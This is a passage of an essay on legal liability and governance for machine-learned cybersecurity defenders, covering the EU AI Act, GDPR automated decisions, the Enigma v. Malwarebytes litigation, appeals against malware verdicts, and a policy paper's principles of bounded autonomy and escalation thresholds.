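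The principle is not enough when several parties could each have prevented the harm alone. Suppose the first three rows of the table are all true. Better testing, a stricter permission or a prompt answer would each have got the wages out on time, so the principle applies to three companies and gives no way to divide the bill among them. One could charge the company that could have prevented the harm most easily, which here is probably the manufacturer, since it only had to change one setting. But it is often obvious only afterwards which precaution was easiest.

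Sometimes nobody could have prevented the error with reasonable effort. Any defender that catches stolen passwords will occasionally lock out an honest traveller, even with a good model and alert staff. It seems fair for the operator to bear that loss, because it gets the protection and can budget for the mistakes, while the clerk had no say. This assigns the loss to whoever benefits from the defender, rather than to whoever had the power to prevent the error.

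A vendor can keep control of a verdict, as Microsoft does when it ignores some of its customers' exceptions, and still use its licence to limit what it will pay if the verdict is wrong. The employees whose wages were late probably have no contract with the vendor, so what they can demand depends on the law.

### Whether the EU AI Act covers a security defender

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Most learned defenders are probably not high-risk systems, although any operator of one would want these features.

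Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. The closest entry covers "safety components" in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Under Recital 55, a safety component directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, or people's health and safety and property, and components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify. So a malware classifier at a power company falls outside this entry, even if it could disconnect a control server by mistake.

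The exclusion has limits. A recital helps courts interpret a law's articles but can't override them, and the meaning of "solely" is open to dispute. A system that looks for intruders and also shuts off pumps when the pressure becomes dangerous has a second purpose, so the exclusion may not cover it. A tool that scores employees as possible insider threats might fall under another entry in Annex III, for systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour.

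If a defender isn't high-risk, Articles 12 and 14 don't bind its vendor, and Article 26 doesn't require its operator to appoint competent people to oversee it or to keep its logs for at least six months. A vendor can still promise all this in a contract. The exclusion makes sense for software that only raises alerts, but it is harder to justify for a system that may isolate control servers on its own.

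These duties do not apply yet, even to high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices.

### Automatic account blocks under the GDPR

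The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, may give the payroll clerk more protection. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right belongs to individuals, so a company can't use it when a defender blocks its software.

The defender locked the clerk's account without human involvement, so the main question is how serious the effect was. An hour without email is unlikely to be serious enough, but losing an account on which somebody's income depends may well be. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not convinced that their involvement was much more than symbolic, and treated the decisions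 as automated. An operator therefore can't rely on an analyst's approval to stop a lockout from being treated as automated if the analyst approves every lockout without checking it.

Article 22 allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. Where the operator relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the decision. Recital 71 mentions the security and reliability of a service among the purposes for which a law may authorise automated decisions. So the GDPR does not forbid automatic lockouts, but in serious cases it can require a way to challenge them, which is of little use if nobody reviews the challenge until after the user's work was due.

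These duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data. For a work account, this is normally the employer. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company that only calculates a score can itself be making an automated decision if others rely heavily on that score. A vendor whose customers automatically disable every account above a certain risk score seems to be in a similar position. The ruling concerned credit, so it is uncertain how far it applies to security.

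### Voluntary guidance

NIST published a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile in December 2025. It applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to three tasks: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The first two both apply to a machine-learned defence, because it is a security tool and also a system that attackers may target. Companies don't have to follow the profile unless a regulator or a contract requires it.

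That same month, CISA, the American government's civilian cybersecurity agency, issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with Australian and other allied agencies. It covers AI in industrial systems, including AI agents. The agencies advise operators to keep people responsible for safety and to plan for the AI's failure. This document is also advisory, so it gives a harmed employee or supplier no right to compensation, though a lawyer could cite it as evidence of what a careful operator would have done.

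### Enigma v. Malwarebytes

The longest legal fight over a vendor's verdict is between two American security companies, Enigma and Malwarebytes. Enigma sells SpyHunter, which removes malware, and RegHunter, a privacy tool. Malwarebytes left both programs alone from 2008 until October 2016, when it revised its criteria for potentially unwanted programs (PUPs, its name for PUAs) and began quarantining both. The Northern District of California's *Enigma Software Group USA LLC v. Malwarebytes Inc* (2024) summarises Enigma's complaint, which also alleges that users who restored a program soon found it quarantined again.

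Enigma sued Malwarebytes two days after the criteria changed. It had already sued Bleeping Computer, a review site that it said earned commissions from Malwarebytes, and it claimed that the new verdicts were retaliation. The Ninth Circuit, the appeal court above the district court in California, sets out this allegation in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc* (2023).

| Date | Court | Ruling |
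|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | District court | Dismissed the case because the law protects a vendor's decision to block a program |
| 2019 | Ninth Circuit | Revived it because that protection doesn't cover decisions driven by hostility to competition |
| 2021 | District court | Dismissed it again because the labels were opinions |
| June 2023 | Ninth Circuit | Revived most of it because "malicious" and "threat" can be factual claims |
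| June 2024 | District court | Refused to dismiss the three remaining claims |

The first ruling relied on a part of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act that protects companies supplying tools to filter material they or their users consider objectionable. Fenwick's *Malwarebytes Obtains Section 230 Win* explains that under this ruling a vendor didn't have to show good faith. Malwarebytes (2017) called the ruling a win for all security providers and attributed it to an earlier Ninth Circuit decision, Zango v. Kaspersky.

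Since 2019, vendors in the Ninth Circuit's territory have had weaker legal protection when they block a competitor's program. They are still generally protected when they block adware from a company in another business. The Supreme Court declined to hear Malwarebytes' appeal. In *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law*, the law professor Eric Goldman calls this exception for competitors undefined and thinks it has added nothing of value. It is hard to apply, since a vendor may tighten its criteria for good reasons and hurt a rival in doing so. But without any exception, a vendor could disable a competitor's product on its customers' machines without facing a claim.

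The two motives can mix. In December 2016, Enigma released an installer that disabled Malwarebytes' product so that SpyHunter could run, and Malwarebytes then began blocking Enigma's websites as malicious. Malwarebytes had an honest reason to block software that disabled its product, but its dispute with a rival also gave it a less honest one.

### When "malicious" is a factual claim

Enigma's main remaining claim is false advertising under the Lanham Act, an American law on unfair competition. The claim requires a false statement of fact, not an opinion. The Ninth Circuit held, by two to one, that when a security company tells users that a rival's program is "malicious" or a "threat", a reasonable person would take the program to be malware. The majority said that whether a program is malware is "largely a question of objective fact", because the word implies that somebody created the software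 to get unauthorised access for a nefarious purpose. It considered "potentially unwanted program" too vague to be a factual claim.

Judge Bumatay dissented. He thought all three labels were subjective and warned that vendors could now be liable whenever a court disagreed with their classification.

The majority is right about ransomware, and a court, unlike a defender, can examine emails and question witnesses about intent. But because the majority chose a definition based on intent, a vendor could follow its own published list correctly and still make a false statement. The ruling also gives vendors a reason to use the vaguest label available, because they can block a program just as completely if they call it "potentially unwanted". Users would then learn less about why the program was blocked.

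In 2024, Malwarebytes argued that its labels were part of a product and so couldn't be advertising. Judge Edward Davila rejected this for the time being. Enigma had alleged that the labels appeared during a free trial, close to an "Upgrade Now" button. It also alleged that hundreds of Enigma customers had complained and some had cancelled their orders. Malwarebytes also argued that nobody would be misled because it had published its criteria. The judge thought it was too early to decide how well those disclosures worked.

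Goldman objects that the same label appears in the free and paid versions, so it would count as advertising before a customer pays but not afterwards. He expects vendors to stop classifying other security products as threats even when they deserve it. That would be a loss, because criminals have long sold fake antivirus programs. Tushnet (2024), in *Is a free trial version “commercial speech”?*, finds the free trial a harder question than Goldman does, and thinks the order may apply only to labels that come with an invitation to upgrade.

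The *Harvard Law Review* comment *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc* reads the case as being about what happens when nonhuman technologies speak. Judge Davila readily treated the labels as Malwarebytes' own speech. A vendor probably can't escape responsibility for a label by pointing out that a model produced it.

The June 2024 order, issued almost eight years after Enigma sued, appears to be the latest public ruling. All five rulings decided only whether the lawsuit could continue, and for that purpose the judges assumed that Enigma's allegations were true. No court has found that the labels were false or that Malwarebytes meant to harm a competitor.

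### Appeals by software makers

For most software makers, the practical remedy is to ask the vendor to change its verdict. Microsoft, for example, lets developers submit a wrongly detected file through a web portal. VirusTotal only passes on other companies' verdicts, so a developer whose program has 24 detections there has to approach the vendors one by one. If some of them copied the verdict or share an engine, correcting the original mistake may clear several detections at once.

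A vendor that hears an appeal is judging its own decision, and sometimes a competitor's product. In 2018 an Enigma affiliate asked Malwarebytes to explain and reconsider its verdict on a new version of SpyHunter. According to the complaint, Malwarebytes gave no formal explanation and changed nothing. After a court dismissed the case in 2021, Malwarebytes emphasised that its criteria were public and that users could take a program out of quarantine. Public criteria help a developer argue that the vendor misapplied them, but the developer can't restore its program on thousands of customers' machines.

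Under a fair procedure, the vendor would tell the developer which criterion the program broke and which version of the criteria applied, set a deadline for deciding the appeal, and give the case to someone who did not make the original decision. The deadline matters because a program with 200 downloads a day loses up to 2,000 during a ten-day appeal. Vendors have good reason to withhold some details, since malware authors can appeal too. A malware author who learns that a file scored 0.93 because of two particular features knows what to change. Naming the broken criterion, such as "records activity without consent", gives an honest developer enough to respond without disclosing how the vendor detected the violation.

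A successful appeal should also correct the training data, or the model may flag the developer's next version for the same reason.

### Four principles for machine-speed defence

The lockout, the GDPR and the Enigma case all concern harm to identifiable people or companies. A defender in a power grid can also cause harm in another country before anyone knows it has acted. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026), a policy paper for Canada's Balsillie School of International Affairs, describes a "governance latency gap", which arises when safe operation requires action faster than people can authorise it. In the paper's scenario, a defender detects malicious commands aimed at a substation's protective equipment. Within milliseconds it isolates part of the network and reroutes control traffic. These actions may disturb a neighbouring grid.

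They accept that fully agentic defenders, which choose their own responses without real-time approval, are still largely conceptual, and that operators of real grids tightly constrain their systems. Their four principles are for when those constraints loosen.

| Principle | What the operator would do | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded autonomy | Write an "autonomy envelope" of permitted actions, protected equipment, time limits and fallbacks | Whether each logged action was inside the envelope |
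| Escalation thresholds | Have the defender ask a person or reduce its own authority when a limit is crossed | Whether it did so each time its figures crossed a limit |
| Auditability | Keep protected records of inputs, assessments, actions and versions | Whether an outsider can reconstruct a sample of decisions |
| Cross-border coordination | Notify neighbours and agree on shared standards and channels | How quickly the notices arrived |

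The paper expresses the second principle as a rule. The defender must escalate if any one of these holds:

t > T, or confidence < τ_C, or risk > τ_R, or externality > τ_X

Here t is presumably how long the defender has been acting alone, and externality is the effect on outsiders. Somebody has to choose the limits, T and the three τ values, and Yazdinejad and colleagues suggest no figures. Crossing any one limit is enough to send an action to a person. If each condition holds for 5% of a defender's actions, between 5% and 20% of them will need a person, depending on how much the conditions overlap. At 1,000 actions a day, that is 50 to 200 requests. An operator could follow the rule and still avoid these requests by setting the limits so loosely that the defender never escalates.

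The rule also works least well in the emergencies that motivate the paper. If a substation needs isolating within milliseconds, no person can answer a request in time, so the outcome depends on the reduced-authority mode that the operator designed beforehand. The externality condition is hard to apply because a defender has little information about the neighbouring grid. The two operators could instead list in advance the connections whose loss would affect both. The draft is also inconsistent about deception, such as the use of decoy systems. It gives deception as an example of an action that the defender may take alone, then includes it among the triggers for asking a person.

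The paper names no enforcer and no penalties, so nobody could enforce its principles as written. A national energy regulator could fix much of this for the first and third principles by making an approved envelope a condition of a grid operator's licence, requiring a named manager to sign it, and comparing the logs with it after every incident. The signature would also address one of the main concerns in the paper, that nobody makes an accountable decision when a machine acts in milliseconds, because the manager would already have approved what the machine was allowed to do.

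Checking the second principle would require tests as well as logs. Yazdinejad and colleagues want to measure missed escalations, but if a defender is wrongly confident, its logs will show no crossed limit. An inspector would have to stage attacks and faults known to require escalation, and count how often the defender fails to escalate.

The fourth principle is the hardest to enforce. A regulator in one country can't fine an operator in another, and the OECD's AI principles and the UN's norms for cyberspace don't bind private companies. The UN norms deal with what states intend, but companies will run most of these defenders. Neighbouring grid operators could write notification deadlines and compensation into the contracts for their shared power lines. A factory that lost power because of a foreign defender's mistake would still have to find out which company's system caused the outage, and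 would probably need that company's logs to do so.
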